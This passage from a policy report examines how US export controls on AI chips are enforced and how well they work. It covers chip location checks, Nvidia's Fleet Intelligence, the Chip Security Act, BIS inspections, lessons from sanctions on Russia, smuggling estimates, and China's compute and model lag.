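The estimated cost is less than $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the servers. That is cheap for an industry in which one large order can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But chips can respond only after someone has installed and connected them, so the check cannot track a crate of chips from one warehouse to another. If a chip never responds, someone has to investigate whether it is in storage, broken or in China.

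### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends data about the chips to an Nvidia service. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool works with the H100's generation of chips and the two after it, but provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the newer two. Reports from the many H100s and H200s already abroad are therefore easier to fake.

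The tool was voluntary at first. Nvidia then reportedly required South-East Asian cloud companies to use it if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect deliveries in person. Nvidia has not announced a start date or a penalty for refusing. Because it controls who gets its newest chips, it could enforce the rule without government help, but only on customers that still want to buy from it.

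Congress may require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's version does not force companies to track chips or build in a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The department could accept existing business practices instead, and could waive parts of the law that would harm American competitiveness.

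The Chip Security Act permits "periodic" audits at the buyer's site as one mechanism. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company can prepare for visits at regular intervals. The Commerce Department could solve this by ordering random visits, but the Act does not require it to.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. The package had not yet passed, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

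### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad has since made the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, although a tool that works with willing customers may still fail against smugglers.

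Security is a more serious concern. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had none, and argued that an off switch would give hackers a way to attack every customer at once. A chip can reply to a timed message for tracking without an off switch, but any new firmware can contain mistakes, and customers must trust whoever signs the updates.

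The privacy objection depends on how much information the monitoring sends out. A timed reply reveals a chip's approximate location but nothing about its workload. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia much more, including data on the condition and inventory of a customer's chips. A foreign bank or ministry may not want an American company to have that data, especially if American officials can ask for it. Sending the government only the result of the location check would reduce the problem, but Nvidia would still hold the other data.

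Chipmakers also fear losing exports. Three American companies replied in a letter to Congress that reliable checks would speed up licences, open new markets and lead to larger contracts, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik, citing an NBC report. The three develop location technology and would profit from the law, but their argument is plausible for buyers in Malaysia or Thailand, who now wait for licences partly because BIS cannot tell where their chips will end up. It is weaker for buyers who need no licence and could choose Chinese chips that do not report to US authorities.

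### End-use checks

BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Of these, 54 took place before a licence decision and 1,786 after shipment. The figures cover all controlled goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

Officers posted at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. BIS had around ten such officers in the mid-2020s, who each made roughly 160 checks a year. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that BIS has asked Congress for 40 more officers for 2027 and a total budget of $450 million instead of $235 million. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

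Avellar and Grunewald describe how a thorough visit would work. The company first sends its licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of its server racks. Inspectors then pick servers at random, compare their serial numbers with the list, look for signs of tampering and check that the machines work. BIS's own records are a poor substitute for the company's list because they show what suppliers have shipped over the years, not what should be in the building today.

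The Super Micro case shows why it matters that inspectors switch the machines on. Besides the dummy servers, prosecutors describe a defendant posing as an assistant from a local law firm and the buyer paying for off-site entertainment during an auditor's visit. An inspector who only reads labels can mistake a box with the right sticker for the real machine. It is much harder to fake the proof of identity that a running chip produces with its secret key.

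### How many servers to check

Inspectors do not have to examine every server. If they choose at random from a large stock, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − share missing)^number checked

If 50 of a site's 1,000 servers are missing, checking 20 servers at random gives a 64% chance of noticing, and checking 60 gives about 95%.

Choosing the right site to visit is much harder than noticing missing servers on arrival. Suppose one of a hundred data centres has sold off its servers, and BIS visits ten of the hundred at random in a year. Even with a 95% chance of noticing on arrival, BIS has only a 9.5% chance of finding the missing batch that year. Checking every server at each site would raise that chance only to 10%, while visiting twice as many sites would raise it to 19%.

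Cheaper inspections could help even if each is less reliable. An auditor can direct an employee around the building by video and ask for unexpected actions, such as holding up a code, to guard against recorded or AI-generated footage. BIS could also order owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald think this would disturb data centres little, since one study found that operators already replace about nine in every 2,000 chips a year. But operators can usually choose when to make a repair, so the comparison slightly understates the disruption. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip.

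All these inspections start from a list of places where chips are supposed to be, so they can miss chips kept elsewhere. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme at other sites. Inspectors can use trade records and power checks to identify suspicious buyers, but insiders may know more. Singapore's server fraud case began with an anonymous tip. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines collected in successful cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An informant would receive at least $9.5 million from a $95 million fine, the size of the one BIS imposed on the software company Cadence in 2025. A reward that large could persuade a warehouse manager who has seen dummy servers arrive to report them.

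## What the chip controls on Russia show

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their partners banned the sale to Russia of electronics it uses in missiles and drones. Russia kept buying many of them through third states. These governments have spent more than four years trying to close those routes, first by persuading other governments and later by threatening companies, banks and finally a whole country. Economists can measure the results unusually well because the controls came suddenly and most of Russia's trading partners kept publishing their customs records.

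### A shared list

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly series from the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), lists twelve governments and blocs in the coalition: the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Switzerland, Norway, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore therefore has its own controls on Russia, although it does not enforce the American chip controls on China.

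The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan share a list of "common high priority" goods that Ukraine has found in Russian weapons or Russia needs to make weapons. The list covers 50 customs codes in six groups, from integrated circuits to computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools.

By early 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock et al., 2024) reports that 95% came from companies based in coalition countries, including 72% from American companies, and only 4% from Chinese ones. Many were ordinary commercial parts also used in cars and factory equipment, so their makers had thousands of legitimate customers and little idea where each part ended up.

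### How the goods kept arriving

Bilousova and colleagues used records of individual Russian imports to trace high-priority goods. The coalition's share of the trade shrank at each stage between the designer and the Russian border.

| Stage, January to October 2023 | Share in coalition countries, by value |
|---|---|
| Producer's headquarters | At least 43.9% |
| Manufacture | 20.9% |
| Final sale to Russia | 9.7% |
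| Shipment to Russia | 4.8% |

An American company might have a chip made in Malaysia and sell it to a distributor. The distributor might then sell it to a customer in Hong Kong, who resells it to Russia and ships it from Shenzhen. Sellers in mainland China accounted for 38% of Russia's purchases and those in Hong Kong for 31%, followed by Türkiye with 7% and the United Arab Emirates with 3%.

The Russian records miss part of the trade with Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia and can send goods there with few checks. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, studied this route using monthly EU and British exports from January 2017 to December 2023. They combined three comparisons: exports before and after the sanctions, exports to these three countries and to the rest of the world,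 and exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods. An import boom in Kyrgyzstan would have raised exports of unsanctioned goods as well, and higher world demand for a product would have raised exports to other countries, so neither could explain a rise confined to sanctioned goods going to these three countries.

They found that exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries grew by about 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods, with no sign of a difference before March 2022. The new routes took two to four months to set up.

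About half of the unusual trade never reached its stated destination. European lorries can cross Russia on the way to Central Asia, and many loads seem to have stayed in Russia. Before the war, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded importing 89% to 110% of the vehicle parts that the EU and Britain recorded sending them. In 2022 they recorded only 30%. Comparing exporters' and importers' customs records worked well because the gap was sudden, large and absent from trade with countries that do not border the customs union.

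Trade rerouted through third states replaced only around 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. Chinese, Turkish and other neutral suppliers filled much more of the gap with their own sales. But for over 450 product types, rerouting replaced more than half of the lost trade. In Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, the extra trade from advanced economies was equivalent to 8% to 11% of GDP in 2022, which gave their governments a strong reason not to examine it too closely.

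The customs codes cover more goods than the sanctions do, so some of this trade may have been legal. The data also stop at the end of 2023, before several of the strongest measures against third states.

### How much less Russia imports

KSE's two main data sets differ on the size of the fall. In the Russian records, imports of high-priority goods averaged $1.04 billion a month from January 2021 to February 2022, dropped to $565 million from March to July 2022, and returned to $1.04 billion in the last five months of that year. Bilousova and colleagues give an average of $932 million for January to October 2023, 10% below the level before the sanctions. But their total for those ten months is $8.77 billion, or $877 million a month, which is about 15% below that level. The $932 million average fits their figures only if it covers August 2022 to October 2023.

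Risinger and Hilgenstock report that imports fell by more than half and stayed down for an extended period. They use other countries' reported exports to Russia because complete Russian records are not available after 2023. In the series' April edition, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) acknowledge that this method undercounts the trade. Third states have a reason to hide sales to Russia, the UAE publishes no product-level figures, and China and Hong Kong seem to report less than Russian customs recorded.

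Russia's recorded chip imports far exceed the exports that its trading partners report. Russian records show semiconductor imports of about $206 million a month in 2023. In the partners' figures, Hong Kong is Russia's largest supplier of integrated circuits, but its sales barely match the Netherlands' earlier sales of about $20 million a month. The categories are not identical, but a difference that large suggests that much of the trade is missing from the partners' statistics.

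A fall of more than half therefore probably overstates the decline in trade. But the 15% fall in 2023 probably understates the effect of the controls, because Russia needed far more of these goods in wartime and was paying higher prices for them. If prices had risen by 50%, a 15% fall in spending would mean Russia bought 43% fewer goods.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion by counting product types. Between 2021 and 2023, suppliers outside the coalition fully replaced the lost imports for 73% of the high-priority products. However, this count gives a type of bearing the same weight as a type of processor, and Risinger and colleagues found that Russia had little trouble finding new suppliers of mechanical parts but continued to struggle with integrated circuits.

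### What Russia pays

All the studies find that Russia pays more, though they differ widely on how much. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that import prices for high-priority goods rose 122%, and attribute the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to suppliers taking bigger margins after Western competitors left. Chupilkin and colleagues find that prices at the Chinese border rose 10% to 15% more for sanctioned dual-use and industrial goods bound for Russia than for other goods.

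A study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese prices for sanctioned goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% in a comparison group. Press accounts disagree about that group, which Fortune (2025) describes as other countries' exports and The Moscow Times (2025) as similar goods shipped to other countries. In 2024 Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, so the average price roughly doubled.

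Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for goods under the same codes, a premium of about 300%. Russia already paid a premium in 2021, however, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. Its premium over world prices across all suppliers was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes and warn that the results depend heavily on the method.

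### Visits and transit bans

The sanctioning governments first tried persuasion. In the first half of 2023, the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, and American officials visited governments along the main routes. Türkiye stopped letting sanctioned Western goods pass through to Russia in March. The EU also restricted transit through Russia of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) in February and of industrial goods in June.

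The unusual exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan began to decline in March 2023 but were still substantial in December. The visits, the transit rules and a growing fear of American penalties all came at about the same time, so their effects on the overall decline cannot be separated. However, in 2023 the share of dual-use goods lost on the way fell relative to that of unsanctioned goods, while the shares of industrial and luxury goods did not, and this part of the decline is consistent with the first transit ban.

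### Listing firms

Washington and Brussels also continue to add individual intermediaries to their sanctions and export-control lists. In July 2026 the EU added two Kazakh companies, three Kyrgyz companies and a Kyrgyz bank, according to *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package* (Ismailov, 2026). In October it announced sanctions on another three people and nine entities for importing sanctioned goods and helping Russia avoid energy and financial restrictions (Council of the EU, *Closing loopholes*, 2026).

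None of the studies above isolates the effect of these listings on trade, but sales were spread across many sellers, which suggests the effect was limited. The largest seller of high-priority goods in the Russian records, a Hong Kong company, sold $159 million worth in the first ten months of 2023, less than 2% of the total. The 15 largest sellers together accounted for about 14%. Even if listings had closed all 15 and nobody had replaced them, Russia would have kept most of its supply.

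Replacement suppliers are also easy to find, because a new one needs little more than a registered company and someone the Russian buyer trusts. The Insider's *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan* describes a Kyrgyz company and its Russian partner, both under American sanctions for their role in buying Czech machine tools. The two companies' founders had competed on the same fishing team.

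### A clause against re-export

In December 2023 the EU adopted a rule requiring exporters' contracts to forbid buyers from re-exporting sensitive goods to Russia. Since 20 March 2024, the rule has applied to sales of high-priority and certain other sensitive goods to most countries outside the coalition. The contract must also include adequate remedies for a breach, such as a penalty or the right to cancel. Older contracts could run without the clause until 20 December 2024 at the latest.

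The clause binds buyers whose governments have not adopted EU sanctions, because the buyers accept it as a condition of sale. It also lets an honest exporter stop supplying a suspicious distributor without breaking the contract. But it binds only the first buyer. If a Turkish distributor sells bearings to a local shop that sends them to Russia, the exporter has to discover the resale and then pursue the distributor.

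Its effect on trade is unknown. Chupilkin and colleagues' data end three months before it took effect, and the KSE trackers do not separate its impact from that of the American threat to banks, which began at almost the same time.

### The threat to banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which exposed foreign banks to secondary sanctions, which penalize people or firms in third states for dealing with a sanctioned target. A bank that handles significant transactions for Russia's military industry can lose access to the American financial system. Losing dollar payments would cost most international banks far more than they earn in fees from a few Russian customers. The order therefore gives a bank in Mumbai or Istanbul a reason to refuse a payment that is legal under local law.

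India's exports to Russia of one group of high-priority goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, were between about $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023. They reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the threat of secondary sanctions, citing a warning that the US Treasury's deputy secretary reportedly sent to Indian banks.

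The timing leaves some doubt because the letter reportedly went out in July and exports peaked a month later. Banks may have let existing orders finish, or the August peak may have been a few large deliveries that would not have continued anyway. Malaysia's high-priority exports to Russia also peaked that August, at $20 million, and were below $1 million in most months of 2025. A common cause, such as American pressure, is plausible, but the tracker does not identify a cause for Malaysia's decline.

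There is better evidence that banks can restrain this trade in general. Chupilkin and colleagues compared goods that importers usually buy with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller, with goods they usually buy without one. Exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's neighbours rose much less in the first group. Banks check both parties before issuing or confirming these letters. The difference appeared even before the 2023 order.

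The threat affected China's role much less. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia's price premium did not rise immediately after the order, as it might have if payments had suddenly become much riskier. China still supplies about three-quarters of the goods in the partners' data. Some of these goods may be Western, since KSE Institute (2026) warns that public statistics cannot separate Chinese products from Western ones sent through China.

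### Banning exports to a whole country

The EU's most severe measure is its anti-circumvention tool, created in June 2023, which lets it ban exports of particular goods to an entire third country. The text quoted by the campaign group Freedom for Eurasia allows the EU to use it only as an exceptional last resort, when listings and further talks with the country have clearly failed. The EU does not have to prove that any exporter or government intended to break the sanctions.

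It first used the tool on 23 April 2026, banning exports of CNC machines and certain radio equipment to Kyrgyzstan. In its July package, it went back to listing individual companies in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. As of early December, it was not known to have used the tool against any other country.

The case against Kyrgyzstan rested on trade data. RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules* cites a draft showing that EU exports of these goods to Kyrgyzstan had risen by nearly 800% in the first ten months of 2025 compared with the period before the invasion. Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia had risen by about 1,200%. The report does not give the value of these exports, and large percentages can come from a small starting point. In Bishkek that February, O'Sullivan said companies were importing such equipment only to send it on to Russia, according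 to the Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion*.

All 27 EU governments had to agree to the proposed ban. Vetoes by Hungary and Slovakia delayed the wider package from February to April, according to Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package*. Traders therefore had more than two months' public warning, enough time to bring in machines or arrange another route.

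A senior Kyrgyz minister, Daniyar Amangeldiev, worried about the ban's effect on his country's image. He later denied a report that Kyrgyzstan would sue the EU and told The Insider that Kyrgyzstan was ready to act against companies supplying Russia. The Kremlin defended the re-exports, saying Kyrgyzstan was pursuing its own interests. The EU kept talking to Kyrgyzstan. *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan’s Russia Trade Under Scrutiny* (Bland, 2026) reports that the EU held a seminar in June for Kyrgyz companies, banks and freight operators.

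No published trade figures show the ban's effect, since the July edition of the KSE tracker covers trade only to the end of 2025. Machine tools will be a hard test of the ban because Russia now depends on China for most of them, so the ban could close the Kyrgyz route completely and barely change Russia's total machine tool imports. They are also the only group of high-priority goods that Russia has imported in larger quantities since the controls began.

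The UK Defence Journal reports that experts doubt whether the EU could ever use the tool against China. Kyrgyzstan buys few European machines, so a ban costs European exporters little. China buys so many high-priority goods from the coalition that re-exports to Russia can't be seen in the trade totals. If the EU banned sales to China, it would give up a much larger market on weaker evidence.

### What carries over to AI chips

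New routes for AI chips could also appear within months, before officials have a full quarter of reliable trade data. Threatening to cut off banks could help with AI chips too, because a buyer of $100 million worth of servers usually has to pay through one. But a bank can see the payment and not where the servers go, and a Chinese company's rent for chips in Johor looks like any other cloud bill. American officials would also take a much greater financial risk by cutting off a major Chinese bank than a small Central Asian one.

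Listing firms should work better for AI chips than it did for Russia's parts, because AI servers are expensive and a few buyers can account for much of the diversion. Company-1, the alleged front company in the Super Micro case, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in two years. That is more than a quarter of what Russia spent on all high-priority goods in ten months of 2023, and almost 16 times the sales of Russia's largest supplier. Replacing a customer that size is harder than registering another trading company in Bishkek, though some of the servers may not have gone to China.

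Partial enforcement also hurts an AI developer more than a missile factory. Russia mainly wanted cheap, common chips, and a single parcel can hold enough for many weapons. If a $1 million missile contains $10,000 worth of imported chips, quadrupling their price raises the missile's cost by only 3%. A developer that pays 50% more for AI chips gets a third fewer of them for the same budget. It also has to put them in a large data centre, which is easier to find than a small stock of microcontrollers in an arms factory.

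Unlike China, Russia had a large industrial neighbour outside the coalition that could supply it with substitutes. But Chinese developers can rent chips located abroad, whereas a missile must carry its processor. The coalition against Russia also had a common list and broad agreement on its purpose, while many third states in the AI chip trade have not agreed to restrict China.

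## How well the controls on AI compute have worked

Controls on AI compute can succeed by reducing the number of chips the target receives, shrinking its total computing power, weakening its AI, or making its government change its policy. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. For example, China could buy fewer chips and rent more abroad, or have far less compute than the United States and still build models that are nearly as good.

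A claim that the controls worked also needs an estimate of what would have happened without them. Economists studying Russia could compare sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones, before and after the sanctions. AI chips are harder to study this way, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first American controls and demand for chips then rose steeply everywhere. China would have wanted many more chips in 2024 than in 2022 under almost any policy, so a rise in deliveries does not prove that the controls failed.

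### How many chips smugglers delivered

CNAS (2023) expected Chinese buyers to be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year, and proposed that good enforcement should limit the number to tens or hundreds. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Even the lowest estimate is more than ten times the limit proposed in 2023.

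CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large lots and send some of the chips on to China. The model repeatedly draws the number of such companies and the size of their orders from ranges based on press reports. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. These implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

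Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI compute has been smuggled into China. The first started with court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that described missing or diverted chips, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each handles, and added a margin for buyers who arrange their own imports. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

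| Period | Earlier estimate, in H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS, as Epoch converts it) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Total to the end of 2025 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 660,000 |

Epoch's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes this is about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the documented H100-equivalents reached China, the total smuggled would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, but 300,000 at 50%. Epoch allows for rates from 10% to 80% in its main text, but from 10% to 60% in a note.

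The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations also make up about 90% of the documented total of 282,000. Epoch lists 50,000 Megaspeed chips as missing because the company reportedly imported at least 136,000 and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000. If the missing chips were found in a data centre, the documented total would fall to 171,000. A single case can change the other estimates too. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

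Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips. The true number could be lower, because some of the servers may have been ordinary ones and importers may have declared the higher resale price.

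Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that US officials believe smugglers have brought more than 115,000 chips into China. Nvidia replied that Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle because of Huawei's progress. That claim is hard to reconcile with buyers paying one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

Epoch thinks the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing power tripled because smugglers moved to Nvidia's newer B200s. It estimates that smuggled compute totals 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is about a third of the compute inside China, or roughly a fifth of the total including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. CNAS's median estimates of the smuggled share are lower, at 6% of the compute China acquired in 2024 for running models and 10%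 of what it acquired for training them, but they cover one year and an earlier generation of chips.

### Licensed sales

BIS approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, which reports on records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* also reports the approvals.

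These approvals only permit sales, and few of the chips seem to have arrived. The BIS tables, dated 11 May, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July the head of BIS told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

ByteDance and Tencent each received approval for 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, DiDi and Kuaishou for 75,000 each. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, together account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. The former US official Chris McGuire called that share "astonishing" and asked whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The department says its January rule added significant national security requirements.

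The 879,000 licensed chips and the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents cannot meaningfully be added together, because the first figure is the number approved for sale and the second is an estimate of what arrived. Licensed sales also reflect how much compute Washington has decided to let China buy, while smuggling reflects how much gets past the rules. A Malaysian customs officer might have stopped some of the smuggled chips, but has no influence over H200s that Washington lets Nvidia ship from the United States.

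Licensed sales also reduce demand for smuggled chips, so the grey market could shrink even if enforcement does not improve. The approved chips would add at least 879,000 H100-equivalents to the roughly 1.8 million in China at the end of 2025, if all were delivered. IFP estimated in early 2026 that the new rule could permit up to a million chips, with about four times as much compute as China could make that year. But a million H200s would only slightly exceed Huawei's annual output, according to Epoch's later figures.

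### How much compute China has

China has acquired about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, and the United States 72%, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15% and the United States about 75%, but it covers only a set of 500 large systems, so the difference between the two estimates does not show that China's share fell. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that data on Chinese systems should be treated as a lower bound. Estimates can also change when actual ownership has not, as when Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership estimates on 30 April 2026.

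China's small share of AI compute does not by itself show that the controls reduced it. A rough estimate of what China would have bought without them can start from the $50 billion at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued its AI market. At Epoch's price of about $40,000 for a B300, that would buy 1.25 million chips, or about 4.3 million H100-equivalents by TPP. China now makes about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, and smugglers brought in perhaps 480,000 in 2025. On these figures, the controls would have cut China's yearly supply by about two-thirds, even if Chinese companies had made no chips of their own without the controls.

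Chips rented abroad offset much of that reduction. If Chinese companies' rentals abroad grew as fast as the world's stock, they would add about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in a year, and the reduction would shrink from two-thirds to about 30%. The calculation may overstate the reduction, because Huang has an interest in describing a large lost market, some of the $50 billion would go on other equipment, and Nvidia could not have filled every order. Even so, counting the chips that enter China can make the controls look much more effective than counting the compute Chinese developers can use.

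### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia sells about four times as many chips, and each has about seven times the rated computing power. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, its output is 6% of Nvidia's. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

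Smuggling more memory would not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as its whole domestic supply, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch puts Chinese memory two generations behind the leaders, though its forecast depends more on how much memory China can make than on which generation it is. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese memory one generation behind, with a natural chance to catch up around 2028.

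The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is smaller when measured per dollar. If the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with faster memory costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Based on these specifications, Huawei's chip could be competitive for work that depends mostly on moving data, such as generating a model's answers, though Nvidia's better software would widen the gap in practice.

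The controls on chipmaking machines probably explain more of Huawei's weakness than the controls on AI chips do. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* compares advanced chips with older, simpler ones. China could still buy the machines it needed to make the simpler chips, and it has expanded production of them rapidly. They are about as close to a control group as the subject offers, but the comparison is imperfect because simpler chips are easier to make with or without foreign machines.

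### The lag of Chinese models

Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind American ones in software engineering and cyber tasks.

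Seven months is much less than China's shortage of compute would suggest. If performance depended only on compute, the lag would be

lag in years = log(rivals' compute ÷ target's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

With ten times as much compute outside China as inside it, and growth by a factor of 2.5 a year, the formula gives a lag of two and a half years. If the compute used for developers' largest models grew fivefold a year instead, the lag would be about 17 months. Either way, Chinese developers have done better than you would expect from simply counting chips.

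This is partly because the controls take time to affect models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had once sold to China legally, and legal H20 sales continued into 2025. A good Chinese model from 2024 or 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what developers could do after several years without legal access to strong chips.

Following also takes fewer resources than leading. Developers can read published research and avoid failed experiments, and some use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), the chairmen of two House committees named distillation, smuggling and remote access as ways China is trying to catch up. Copying can keep a follower within a few months of the leader whether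 it has a tenth or half of the leader's compute, so the lag is a poor measure of the controls' effect.

The quality of a country's best model also does not show how widely its companies can use that model. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch. A chip shortage may contribute, but so do lower prices and Chinese companies' practice of giving models away.

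The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in time stays the same. If progress speeds up, seven months can separate a model that helps a programmer from one that does most of the programmer's work. The value of a small lag also depends on the purpose of the controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what is really at stake is advanced AI, not semiconductors. A government that expects a few months' lead in advanced AI to be decisive would value a small lag highly. One that wants to keep useful AI out of the Chinese armed forces would gain little from it, because last year's models may already be good enough.

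### Whether sanctions change policy

The United States has not offered to lift the chip controls in return for a particular change in Chinese policy. It came closest to a bargain in the truce of October 2025, but the export rules that each side suspended were only weeks old, so neither was much better off than it had been that summer.

Sanctions in general have a modest record. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg examined 204 episodes since the First World War. They scored each from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its goal and on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if it scored at least 3 on both, and 70 cases (34%) did.

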